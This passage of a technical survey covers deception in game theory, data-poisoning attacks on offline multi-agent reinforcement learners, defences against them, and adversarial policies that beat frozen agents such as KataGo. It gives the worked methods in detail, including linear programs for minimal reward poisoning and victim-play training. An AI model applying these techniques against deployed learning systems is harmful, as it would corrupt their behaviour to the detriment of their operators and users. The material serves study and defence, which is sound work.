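Once $\delta$ exceeds 1/3, the attacker earns less than the 0 it could have guaranteed by playing R. The victim gains from its mistakes because D is the right reply to what the attacker actually does. The threshold equals the probability of D in the honest equilibrium because that probability makes L and R equally good for the attacker.

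The attacker has now made an error about rationality too. It believed that its value of 5 was a worst case, but the calculation considered only victims who best-respond to their beliefs. The linear program's variable $w$ measures this risk. It is the rate at which the attacker's value falls as the victim's expected reward drops below $z^*$, and in the illustration it is 15. A careful attacker could lower $z^*$ to allow for some error. The program would still select L if the allowance were less than 1/3, but with a larger allowance it would select R, and the lie would gain nothing.

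The size of the allowance depends on how the victim errs. In a common model, the victim chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected reward and $\lambda$ measures rationality, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The victim in the illustration expects 1 from U and 0 from D, so it plays D with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$. The attacker loses by playing L if $\lambda$ is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

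Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, used the same model of error to measure how much a deceiver loses by expecting a perfectly rational opponent. The deceiver defends a computer network with decoys. An intruder knows how likely each machine is to have a decoy, but not where the decoys are. Defence planning normally assumes that the intruder always attacks the most rewarding target and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

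Ties turn out to be common, partly because networks contain interchangeable machines and partly because optimal plans tend to make several targets equally attractive. Let $T$ be the set of tied targets, and $D_t$ the defender's reward if the intruder attacks target $t$. The standard plan counts on the largest $D_t$. An intruder who is almost perfectly rational, but not quite, spreads its attacks evenly over the tied targets, so the plan overstates the defender's reward by

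$$\max_{t\in T} D_t-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}D_t .$$

In one of the two main games, five targets tied and the overstatement was about half a point. In the other, nine targets tied, the defender's rewards across them ranged from −63.1 to −91.7, and the overstatement was about 17 points.

Rahman and colleagues compared this plan with one that allows for error, in 144 scenarios where the defender misjudged the intruder and in 25 versions of the game's parameters. The plan that allowed for error did better every time, by 46% to 175%. Its advantage came from the handling of ties. The researchers had expected it to win by spreading decoys over more machines, but the two plans were nearly identical against moderately rational intruders. The study used real vulnerabilities but simulated intruders, so the percentages depend on how well the simulated errors resemble real ones.

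McMahan and colleagues' attacker avoids the problem with ties because it prepares for whichever of the victim's best responses is worst for the attacker. It can still do worse than expected if the victim doesn't play a best response.

### Altered payoffs in zero-sum games

An inception attack cannot work in a game that the victim knows to be zero-sum, because a victim who knows its own rewards also knows the attacker's. In *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025) consider a victim who knows neither its own rewards nor the attacker's. "Honey-X" refers to honeypots (decoy computers that lure intruders) and related tricks.

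The deceiver knows the true table $G$ of what it will pay the victim, but announces an altered table $G'=G+D$. For each of the victim's actions, the sizes of the changes in $D$ may add up to at most a budget $\Delta$. The victim knows $\Delta$ but not $D$.

The victim's half of the earlier table can serve as an example. The value of that zero-sum game is ½. With a budget of 0.6, the deceiver can announce these payments to the victim:

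| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 |

The deceiver has raised the payment at (U, L) from 0 to 0.6 and lowered the one at (D, L) from 1 to 0.4. U now appears to dominate D, so the victim plays U. The deceiver plays L and pays nothing.

One might expect a wary victim to do better. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that it does exactly what a trusting victim does. Whatever mixed strategy $y$ the victim chooses, the worst possibility is that the deceiver has spent its whole budget on overstating the payments for one of its own actions, and then takes that action. This costs the victim $\Delta$, so its worst case is

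$$\min_i\,(G'y)_i-\Delta .$$

The same $\Delta$ is subtracted from every strategy's value, so the ranking doesn't change. In the example, the wary victim expects at least 0 from U instead of at least 0.6, but U is still its best choice.

This result depends on the budget leaving all of the victim's actions equally open to falsification. A victim who knew that some entries were reliable could use them. In an inception attack, too, moderate suspicion may change nothing. The victim in the first illustration still plays U if it gives L a probability below one half, and switches to the coin toss if it gives L a higher probability. But an inception victim knows its own rewards, so it can always fall back on a security strategy, whereas the Honey-X victim can calculate one only for the announced game.

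Gould and Vamvoudakis also consider what a deceiver can guarantee itself if the victim might do anything. It can guarantee only the value of the true game, which it could have had without lying, because the announcement does not change the true payments and the victim might happen to play its true equilibrium strategy. Likewise, in the inception attack, no report can raise the attacker's guarantee above the 0 it secures by playing R. Lying therefore helps a deceiver only if it can predict the victim's response accurately enough.

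Finding the best altered table is harder than finding the best inception attack. The exact method's running time grows exponentially with the size of the game, so Gould and Vamvoudakis also give a faster approximation that solves a series of linear programs. In 100 random games with five actions per player, both methods did better than honest play on average. The exact method gained more, and larger budgets helped both.

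These gains depend partly on the assumption that the victim breaks ties in the deceiver's favor. If the budget in the example were exactly 0.5, the deceiver could announce payments of 0.5 and 1 for U, and 0.5 and 0 for D. The victim would then be indifferent among all strategies that play U at least half the time. Under Gould and Vamvoudakis's assumption, the victim always plays U, so the deceiver pays nothing. If the victim tosses a coin instead, the deceiver pays 0.5 and gains nothing from the lie.

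### What the attacker has to know

McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim's belief set is common knowledge, so the attacker knows what the victim wants, whether it trusts the report and how it turns the report into a prediction. Earlier models of deception made similar assumptions. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes several from hypergame theory, which studies players who disagree about what game they are playing. In one, published in 2013, the deceiver misleads the target about its preferences and has full knowledge of the target.

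It is hard to explain why a rational player would trust its deceiver. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that when two players have opposed interests and messages don't directly affect payoffs, no equilibrium contains an informative message. If a message helped the receiver, it would hurt the sender, who would do better to send something uninformative. Rational receivers therefore ignore such messages.

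A similar argument applies to the illustration, although the players' interests are not entirely opposed. Any attacker who gains when the victim plays U has a reason to report that R is dominant, whether or not it is. A victim who considered this motive would learn little from the report. McMahan and colleagues' victim assumes that the attacker chooses its moves rationally, but doesn't consider that the attacker may choose its reports rationally too.

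But people do fall for an enemy's messages. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) explains this by supposing that some receivers believe what they hear while others assume the opposite. A sender then has to know which group is larger. Suppose a share $b$ of victims in the illustration believe the report, and the rest expect the attacker to do the opposite of what the report implies.

- If the attacker feigns R and plays L, it earns $15b-10$ on average, which is positive when more than two thirds of victims are believers.
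- If it feigns L and plays L, it earns $5-15b$, which is positive when fewer than one third are.
- If believers make up between one third and two thirds of victims, neither report earns a profit, and the attacker should play R.

The second case is a double bluff. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which General Kongming lies in ambush beside the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. The fleeing Cao Cao thinks the fires must be a trick to keep him off that road, so he takes it and runs into the ambush.

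Crawford's model also includes fully rational senders and receivers, who know how common each type is. If rational players are common enough on both sides, their mixed strategies cancel out the gains from fooling less rational players, and everyone's expected payoff is the same as it would be without messages. If rational players are rare, a rational sender profits from less rational receivers, but a rational receiver can predict what a rational sender will do.

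This helps to explain why the Allies pretended in 1944 that they would land at Calais and then landed in Normandy, although a surprise at Calais would have been worth more. A rational defender covers Calais whatever the message, because a mistake there would do more harm. An attack on Normandy therefore succeeds against both rational defenders and believers. Crawford assumes that a surprise at Calais is worth 1.4 times as much as one in Normandy, that there are three believers for every sceptic, and that there are three liars for every truthful sender. Under these assumptions, the Normandy plan is the rational one as long as believers make up less than 58% of receivers and fully rational players less than 26% of senders.

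A victim can also compare the report with what the attacker does. Suppose the players repeat the illustration ten times. The attacker earns a total of 50 if the victim never revises its beliefs, but 5 if the victim discards the report after the first L and tosses a coin from then on. The victim in McMahan and colleagues' work generally cannot react this way, because its policy depends only on the current state and step. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) models players who unknowingly begin with a false picture of the game and correct it when their rewards differ from what they expected.

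An attacker can avoid exposure by always acting as if the false rewards were true. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies this approach in games where the victim commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker then responds. The victim learns the attacker's rewards from its responses, so the attacker has to respond consistently with the false rewards.

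In their example, each player has two actions. The victim earns 1 if both choose their first action, and nothing otherwise. The attacker's second action always pays it a fixed amount, say ½. Its first action pays 1 if the victim chooses its second action, and nothing otherwise. The victim's best commitment is to choose its first action with probability ½, the highest probability at which the attacker will still choose its own first action. Both then earn ½. If the attacker behaves as if its second action paid 0.99, the victim has to reduce that probability to 0.01. The attacker then earns 0.99, and the victim earns 0.01.

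Birmpas and colleagues prove that an attacker can find, in polynomial time, the best rewards to imitate. They also show that an attacker who never drops the pretence cannot push the victim below its security level (0 in the example), because the victim would see that its security strategy earned more and commit to that instead. An inception attacker can do more harm because it drops the pretence when it moves. In the first illustration, the victim gets 0 when it could have secured ½.

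*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a victim who prepares for such imitation. The victim announces how it will treat each type of attacker, knowing that an attacker may then imitate whichever type gets the best treatment.

An agent can deceive an observer without giving up much reward. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) designed policies that misled an observer who inferred an agent's rewards from its behaviour, while still earning at least 98% of the best possible reward. However, no opponent's moves affected that agent's rewards, so the result doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose by deceiving an opponent in a game. An attacker can also mislead through a pattern of past play, without pretending to have any particular rewards. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) treat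 this as a separate kind of deception in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*.

A player who expects deception can still lose because of it. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), an intruder watches how a defender distributes its resources between two assets and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the defender's type. The intruder knows the defender's equilibrium strategy, including how each type would try to mislead it. At one point the intruder must choose which asset to approach, and choosing wrongly makes a difference of 23 points against one type and 26 against the other. The defender does best by keeping the intruder unsure of the defender's type up to that point. This doesn't require the intruder to trust a false report or make a mistake in its reasoning.

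## Poisoning the data from which players learn a game

The victim of an inception attack can fall back on its security strategy because it knows its own rewards. Players who learn a game from recorded data don't have this protection, because they also learn their own rewards from the records.

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack on such players, who learn offline, meaning from a fixed set of records without further practice. Each record lists the state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards. The attacker is an outsider, such as someone who tampers with traffic data to make autonomous vehicles misbehave. The attacker alters the recorded rewards, but not the true game, so that every player adopts the policy the attacker has chosen for it. The attacker also tries to keep the total size of the alterations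 as small as possible.

### Why the attacker aims at dominance

The attacker could try to make the target an equilibrium of the game that the players infer. But rational players can miss an equilibrium, as Ann and Bob did, and the game may have several. The attacker therefore makes each player's target action strictly dominant by a margin $\iota$. If $\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s)$ is player $i$'s target action in state $s$ at step $h$, the poisoned data must satisfy

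$$Q_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;Q_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other players' actions. The Q-values assume that everyone follows the target policy from the next step on.

In a one-shot game, this attack assumes only that players avoid dominated actions, which is also all Bob needed to rule out r. Each player can see from its own recorded rewards that the target action is dominant. It doesn't have to know the others' rewards, think that they are rational or expect them to follow the target, so the attack doesn't rely on the further levels in common knowledge of rationality.

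Wu and colleagues describe the premise the same way for Markov games, but it is a stronger assumption in that setting. Suppose player 1 can take a safe reward of 0 or enter a state where it earns 5 if player 2 follows the target and −5 if not. If the target is to enter, entering is dominant under the definition, because its Q-value is 5, which assumes that player 2 follows the target. But a player 1 who cannot see player 2's rewards has no particular reason to expect that, and may rationally stay out.

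### The cheapest alteration

For a one-shot game with $K$ records, let $r_i^{(k)}$ be player $i$'s original reward in record $k$, and $r_i^{\dagger(k)}$ the altered one. Let $R_i^\dagger(a)$ be the average altered reward over all records of the joint action $a$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{r^\dagger}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_i \big|r_i^{\dagger(k)}-r_i^{(k)}\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger,a_{-i})\ge R_i^\dagger(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota,$$

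with every altered reward between $-b$ and $b$, the limits that the players know. This is a linear program. It has a solution whenever $\iota\le 2b$, because the attacker can always set the rewards for target actions to $b$ and all others to $-b$.

Take the original table of victim and attacker again, but treat both as ordinary players whom an outsider wants to steer to (U, L). Let each of the four outcomes appear once in the data, with $\iota=0.1$ and $b=5$. U already beats D by 1 against R, but it trails by 1 against L. The outsider has to close a gap of 1.1, for example by lowering the row player's reward at (D, L) from 1 to −0.1. For the column player, L beats R by 5 if the row player chooses U, but the two tie if the row player chooses D. Breaking that tie takes another 0.1. The players now see this table:

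| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D | −0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The attack costs 1.2. The row player chooses U and earns nothing, although its security strategy in the true game would have guaranteed ½.

With more records, the outsider saves money by altering the outcomes that appear least often, because only the averages matter. If the data held ten records of (U, L) and two of (D, L), closing the gap of 1.1 would cost 11 by altering the (U, L) records but only 2.2 by altering the (D, L) records.

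The outsider could also save 0.1 by leaving the column player's rewards alone. U would still be dominant for the row player, and (U, L) would be the only equilibrium. But to choose L with confidence, the column player would then have to know the row player's rewards and know that the row player is rational. With the extra 0.1, the outsider doesn't have to rely on the column player knowing either. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) study attackers who change the payoff table itself. They make the general point that strict dominance also controls players who look for Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, but a smaller change to the payoffs may be enough to control them.

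Attacking each player as if it were a lone learner can require changing more data than necessary. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a player's first action earns 3 or 1, depending on the other player's choice, and its second earns 2 or 0. The first action is already dominant, so an attack that accounts for both players' actions doesn't need to change the data. A learner who ignores the other player's actions might see mostly 1s for the first action and mostly 2s for the second, and an attacker who assumed this kind of learner would change the data to make the first action look better.

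### Uncertain learners and missing records

Careful offline learners allow for an error of up to $\rho$ in each average, where $\rho$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of records $N$ grows. Some plan for the low end of this confidence region and others for the high end. The attacker doesn't need to know which, because it makes the target dominant in every game in that region. This requires the lowest plausible value of a target action to exceed the highest plausible value of each alternative by $\iota$. In the example, a $\rho$ of 0.05 widens both gaps by 0.1 and raises the cost from 1.2 to 1.4.

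Over $H$ steps the uncertainty accumulates. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if

$$\iota\le 2b-(H+1)\rho$$

for every state, step and joint action. More data therefore makes learners easier to control, because they become more confident in the poisoned averages, although the attacker has more records to alter.

For the attack to work against every learner, every joint action must appear in the data, in every state and at every step. The attacker edits rewards but doesn't add records, so it cannot influence what a learner assumes about a missing joint action. If (D, L) never appeared, an optimistic learner could assume that D earns 5 there, and U would no longer be dominant. Wu and colleagues prove that whenever an entry is missing, the attack is impossible against some learners. A gap in the data can therefore protect a learner here, although gaps harmed the imitators in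 the three-state game.

### Faking a Nash equilibrium

A later attack needs fewer records. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) consider two-player zero-sum games and aim only to make the target the unique Markov perfect equilibrium. In every state and at every step, player 1's Q-values must satisfy

$$Q(a_1,\pi_2^\dagger)+\iota\;\le\;Q(\pi_1^\dagger,\pi_2^\dagger)\;\le\;Q(\pi_1^\dagger,a_2)-\iota$$

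for all other actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each player would then lose at least $\iota$ by deviating alone.

In a zero-sum game, such a strict equilibrium is always the only one. Pairing player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium in these games. So if player 1 had a different strategy in another equilibrium, that strategy would also be a best response to $\pi_2^\dagger$, which the strict inequality rules out. The same argument works for player 2.

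The condition involves only the target's row and column, so in a game where each player has three actions, the attacker needs records of five of the nine entries.

The attacker also needs a model of how the victims learn, which Wu and colleagues call the attacker's theory of mind. This is the set of games, each described by its Q-values, that the attacker thinks the victims might infer from the poisoned data and then solve. If the victims trust the averages, the set contains one game. If they add and subtract an allowance for error, it may contain two. If they learn from a random part of the data, they could infer any game within some range. The attacker draws a box around the set, with a lower and an upper limit for each Q-value, then solves another linear program to find the smallest alteration that moves the whole box into the region where the target is the unique equilibrium.

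If the box has any width, the attacker cannot fake a unique equilibrium in which players randomise, because tiny changes in the rewards shift the equilibrium probabilities. An attacker who can change the game's real rewards doesn't face this limit. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which such an attacker can install a randomised policy.

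The equilibrium attack requires more of its victims than the dominance attack does. They must solve the game they infer, not just avoid dominated actions. A victim who predicted the other player's move from the recorded frequencies and best-responded to it might not choose the target. But the attack doesn't require common knowledge of rationality. In a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, the equilibrium strategy is also the only security strategy, so a minimax learner, which calculates its worst case from the poisoned rewards, will choose the target too.

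### Comparing the costs

Wu and colleagues test the equilibrium attack on rock-paper-scissors, using a dataset with one record for each entry in rock's row and column. The attacker wants both players to choose rock, and $\iota$ is 0.01. The attacker changes player 1's reward for rock against paper from −1 to 0.01, and for paper against rock from 1 to −0.01. These changes have a total size of 2.02. The dominance attack is impossible because the other four entries are missing. If the dataset had one record for each of the nine entries, making rock dominant would require changes with a total size of 4.02, because rock would also have to earn more than scissors when the opponent plays paper.

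In a second test, two players show heads or tails. Player 1's rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 when the coins match and between −1 and 0 when they don't, and the target is for both to show heads. Wu and colleagues report these average costs:

| Records of each outcome | Equilibrium attack | Dominance attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 18.31 |
| 100 | 99.47 | 198.38 |

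The dominance attack appears to require twice as much change to the rewards, probably because the two attacks count changes differently. In the average version of this game, a match is worth ½ to player 1 and a mismatch −½. Raising player 1's reward for heads against tails to 0.51 makes the target a strict equilibrium and also makes heads dominant for both players. The dominance attack allows for general-sum games, so it would count this change and the opposite change to player 2's reward separately.

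With more players, an attacker may have to change the data far more to make a target action dominant, because the action must be the player's best choice against every combination of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues construct games with $n$ players and $A$ actions each in which the required change grows at least in proportion to $nA^{n-1}$. With two actions each, that factor is 4 for two players and 5,120 for ten.

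### Learners who make mistakes

Neither attack is guaranteed to work against players who ignore the records or know their true rewards. Players who kept learning from real rewards after the attack could also discover that the target was a bad choice.

If the players trust the data but sometimes play the wrong action by mistake, the dominance attack is more reliable than the fake equilibrium. In a one-shot game, one player's mistake gives the others no reason to abandon their target actions, which look best whatever anyone does. The fake equilibrium makes each target action look best only against the other player's target action. The rock-paper-scissors data don't include scissors against paper, so a player who expects paper may prefer scissors.

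The attacker may also need a larger margin if players make mistakes. Wu and colleagues let the margin $\iota$ be as small as the attacker likes, which is enough for players who always maximise. Suppose the row player in the earlier example expects L but makes mistakes in the same way as the simulated intruders, with a rationality $\lambda$ of 10. At a margin of 0.1, it plays D 27% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the attacker needs a margin of 0.46, which raises the cost of the attack from 1.2 to 1.92. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the design of such rewards to players of limited rationality.

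A successful attack may leave its victims vulnerable to other players. If two victims have learned to always play rock, they tie with each other, but an opponent who learned from unpoisoned data can beat either of them every time.

### Defences

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, let an attacker replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records with anything at all. Their learner replaces ordinary least-squares estimates, which a single extreme record can distort without limit, with estimates designed to withstand outliers. They prove that no method can always keep the Nash gap below the order of

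$$Hd\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe the game. In the simplest case, $d$ is the number of entries in the table. If 100 entries have equal shares of the data, an attacker who controls 1% of the records can rewrite everything the learner knows about one entry.

With good coverage, their methods come close to this limit. If the data cover only the equilibrium and deviations by one player at a time, the learner has to know $\varepsilon$ in advance. Without that knowledge, any method that succeeds on clean data can fail badly in some game, however small the corrupted fraction.

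These guarantees assume a limit on how many records the attacker changes, whereas the poisoning attacks minimise the total size of the changes. In the average coin game, the attacker has to raise one entry's average by 1.01, and it can raise a typical record there by at most 1.5. It must therefore alter about two thirds of that entry's records, or 17% of the whole data set. With $H=1$, $d=4$ and $\varepsilon \approx 0.17$, $Hd\varepsilon$ is about 0.7, which is large for a game whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so even the best possible defence may guarantee little.

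*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the defence to general-sum games with any number of players. The data are pairs of recorded games, labelled with the one each player prefers. If the data cover the game well, the part of the Nash gap caused by corruption grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If they cover only an equilibrium and deviations by one player at a time, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Computing these policies is intractable, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster method that finds a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium.

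Defenders can also look for suspicious rewards. Han and colleagues point out that an attack is hard to detect if it uses only values that normally occur in the game, such as −1, 0 and 1. But an attacker who changes the payoff table of a zero-sum game needs at least three values to create a strict equilibrium, because the reward at that equilibrium must lie above some entries and below others. If the game allows only wins and losses, the attacker has to add a third value, which looks out of place. An attacker who edits records instead can avoid this by changing some losses to wins, so that the average reward falls in between.

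Some defences are more developed for single learners. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, to certify both individual actions and total expected reward. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which an attacker with a limited budget can induce a target policy in a class of single-agent problems. Some of these problems are robust even if the learner uses a standard algorithm.

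In games, a learner could also choose a solution that is less sensitive to small changes in rewards. Gonzales and colleagues prove that one type of equilibrium, which allows for imperfect rationality and aversion to risk, moves at most in proportion to a change in the rewards. This would limit the effect of small alterations, but an attacker with a large enough budget could still shift the players' behaviour.

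## Training an attacker against a fixed policy

The attackers in the last two sections planted false information in a report or in the training data. An attacker who can do neither can still train against the victim until it finds something the victim handles badly. It learns an adversarial policy, which beats a particular victim through legal play without being strong in general. This can work even without false beliefs, as long as the victim's policy is not a best response.

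### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

Suppose that a developer has finished training the victim and no longer changes its policy $\pi_v$. For the attacker, the victim's moves are then one more source of chance, like dice. If the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$T_{\pi_v}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where $b$ ranges over the victim's actions and $T$ is the transition rule of the game. Averaging the attacker's reward over $b$ in the same way leaves a problem with only one player. Unlike the opponents that independent Q-learners face, this one really is fixed, so any method for a lone learner will do, and a perfect one would find a best response. The challengers that Littman trained against his soccer players in 1994 were attackers of this kind.

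The attacker needs no theory of how the victim reasons, because it observes the victim's behaviour, including its mistakes. An inception attacker, by contrast, loses money if its victim is less rational than expected. Training this attacker requires a great many practice games against a victim that stays the same. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) consider a fixed victim realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

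In a two-player zero-sum game, the trained attacker also measures the victim. Let $v$ be the value of the game to the victim and $V(\pi_v,\pi_a)$ the victim's expected reward. Then for any attacker $\hat\pi_a$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v)=v-\min_{\pi_a}V(\pi_v,\pi_a)\;\ge\;v-V(\pi_v,\hat\pi_a).$$

In the zero-sum version of the first table, the value is 0.5, and a victim who plays U 30% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2. A half-trained attacker that plays R 90% of the time holds this victim to an expected payoff of 0.34, which proves that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16.

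In a game like Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0. If an attacker wins a share $w$ of its games, the victim's exploitability is then at least $2w-1$. A win rate of 95% gives a lower bound of 0.9, where the maximum is 1. A win rate of 50% gives a lower bound of 0, since a copy of the victim would win that often.

An attacker cannot exploit an exact equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, so a successful attack proves that the victim's training did not reach equilibrium. This inference fails in general-sum games. In Chicken, for example, one driver can hurt another who is playing an equilibrium strategy. Gleave and colleagues left out tasks like driving, where other road users can exploit even an optimal policy.

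### Why self-play leaves something to find

Self-play does not necessarily rule out such attacks, even though each player spends its whole training facing an opponent that tries to beat it. Some idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the versions that people use to train large networks are not guaranteed to.

One reason is that a new version can beat the previous one without becoming harder to beat. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player best-responds to the last one. The versions play rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor but would always lose to the right opponent. Training against a mixture of older versions helps with simple loops like this one, but the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had also trained that way.

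Another reason is that learning proceeds by small adjustments. Two networks can reach a *local* equilibrium, where neither gains from any small change to its policy, even though a very different policy would easily beat one of them. Gleave and colleagues start their attacker from a random network, whose policy is probably very different from any the victim faced in training.

Self-play also leaves parts of the game unvisited, and the lower bound of Freihaut and colleagues arises from the same gap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) add in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play will already have removed the weaknesses that are easy to discover. The remaining weaknesses should therefore be hard to find by chance, and the practical question is how much training an attacker needs to find them.

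### Falling over on purpose

Gleave and colleagues answered this first for simulated robots. Their victims were players released with a 2018 study by Bansal and colleagues for several two-player contests between robots in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner wins by crossing a finish line and a humanoid blocker wins by stopping it. Other contests were a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. Each player observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

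Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps that the victims had trained by self-play. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could watch the victim act but could not inspect its network, and it received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for anything else. The researchers kept the best of five attackers for each victim, which is acceptable for establishing a lower bound because one attacker is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

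The best blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for the normal blocker from the 2018 study. The normal blocker could therefore have gained 39 percentage points by changing its policy, so it and the runner were not close to an equilibrium.

To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the opponent's observed position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99% of contests against the fallen blocker. The table also includes a runner retrained against a random mixture of the normal and the fallen blocker.

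| Runner | Won by the normal blocker | Won by the fallen blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | about 10% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the fallen one. Sight could not hurt an ideally rational player facing a given opponent, because such a player can always ignore what it sees. Here the attack worked through what the runner saw of the opponent's body. Unusual behavior alone does not produce this effect. Opponents that moved at random or lay lifeless won less than 1% of the time in this contest and in sumo, although they won up to half of the penalty shootouts.

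The attack was weaker where the attacker had less freedom. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls first loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it, but against the two others the attacker did worse than normal opponents did. The attacker won much less often when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". An ant's victim observes 15 numbers about its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an attacker can manipulate a victim more when the victim observes more of the attacker's body, though the two kinds of wrestler also differ in other ways.

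Retraining protected the runner only from the attacker used in the retraining. When Gleave and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained runner, a new attacker won at least as often as the first. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is a more ordinary way to stop someone. They thought that repeated retraining might eventually protect a victim against a range of attackers.

### Beating KataGo

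These robots were clumsy by human standards, and more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested that idea on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo trains and searches much as AlphaZero does. Without search, its network plays about as well as a top professional. With 4,096 visits (positions searched) per move, it is much stronger than any human.

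Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because the goal is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The attacker can use the victim's network to evaluate any position but cannot read the network's weights.

The attacker's search works like AlphaZero's, except that it uses the victim's network instead of the attacker's own to choose the opponent's moves. Wang and colleagues mostly used a simple version, which models the victim as playing straight from its network without searching. A more faithful version simulates the victim's whole search, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The simple version underestimates any victim that searches, but in most of their tests this weakened the attacker only a little.

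A new attacker loses every game to KataGo, which gives it little guidance on how to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against early, weaker versions of KataGo first, moved to stronger versions as the attacker improved, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker trained against KataGo exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the technicality put the attacker ahead, which ended the game. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games played against it.

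Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched victim, and this one was harder to stop. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker places a small group in the open and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. Meanwhile, the attacker encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but it does not detect the threat. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

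| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched victim, and the others are for the original. KataGo gets harder to beat as it searches more, but only slowly. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% is above one half, which is enough to show that KataGo is exploitable at that setting. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help it.

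Human amateurs beat this attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a loop like rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research had argued that games like Go contain fewer such loops as players become more skilled. If so, KataGo's skill should have protected it from an opponent this weak.

Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to play the same attack unaided, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. KataGo's developer recalls in a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that people first noticed the problem with ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021. Nobody seems to have used it to win games before the trained attacker did.

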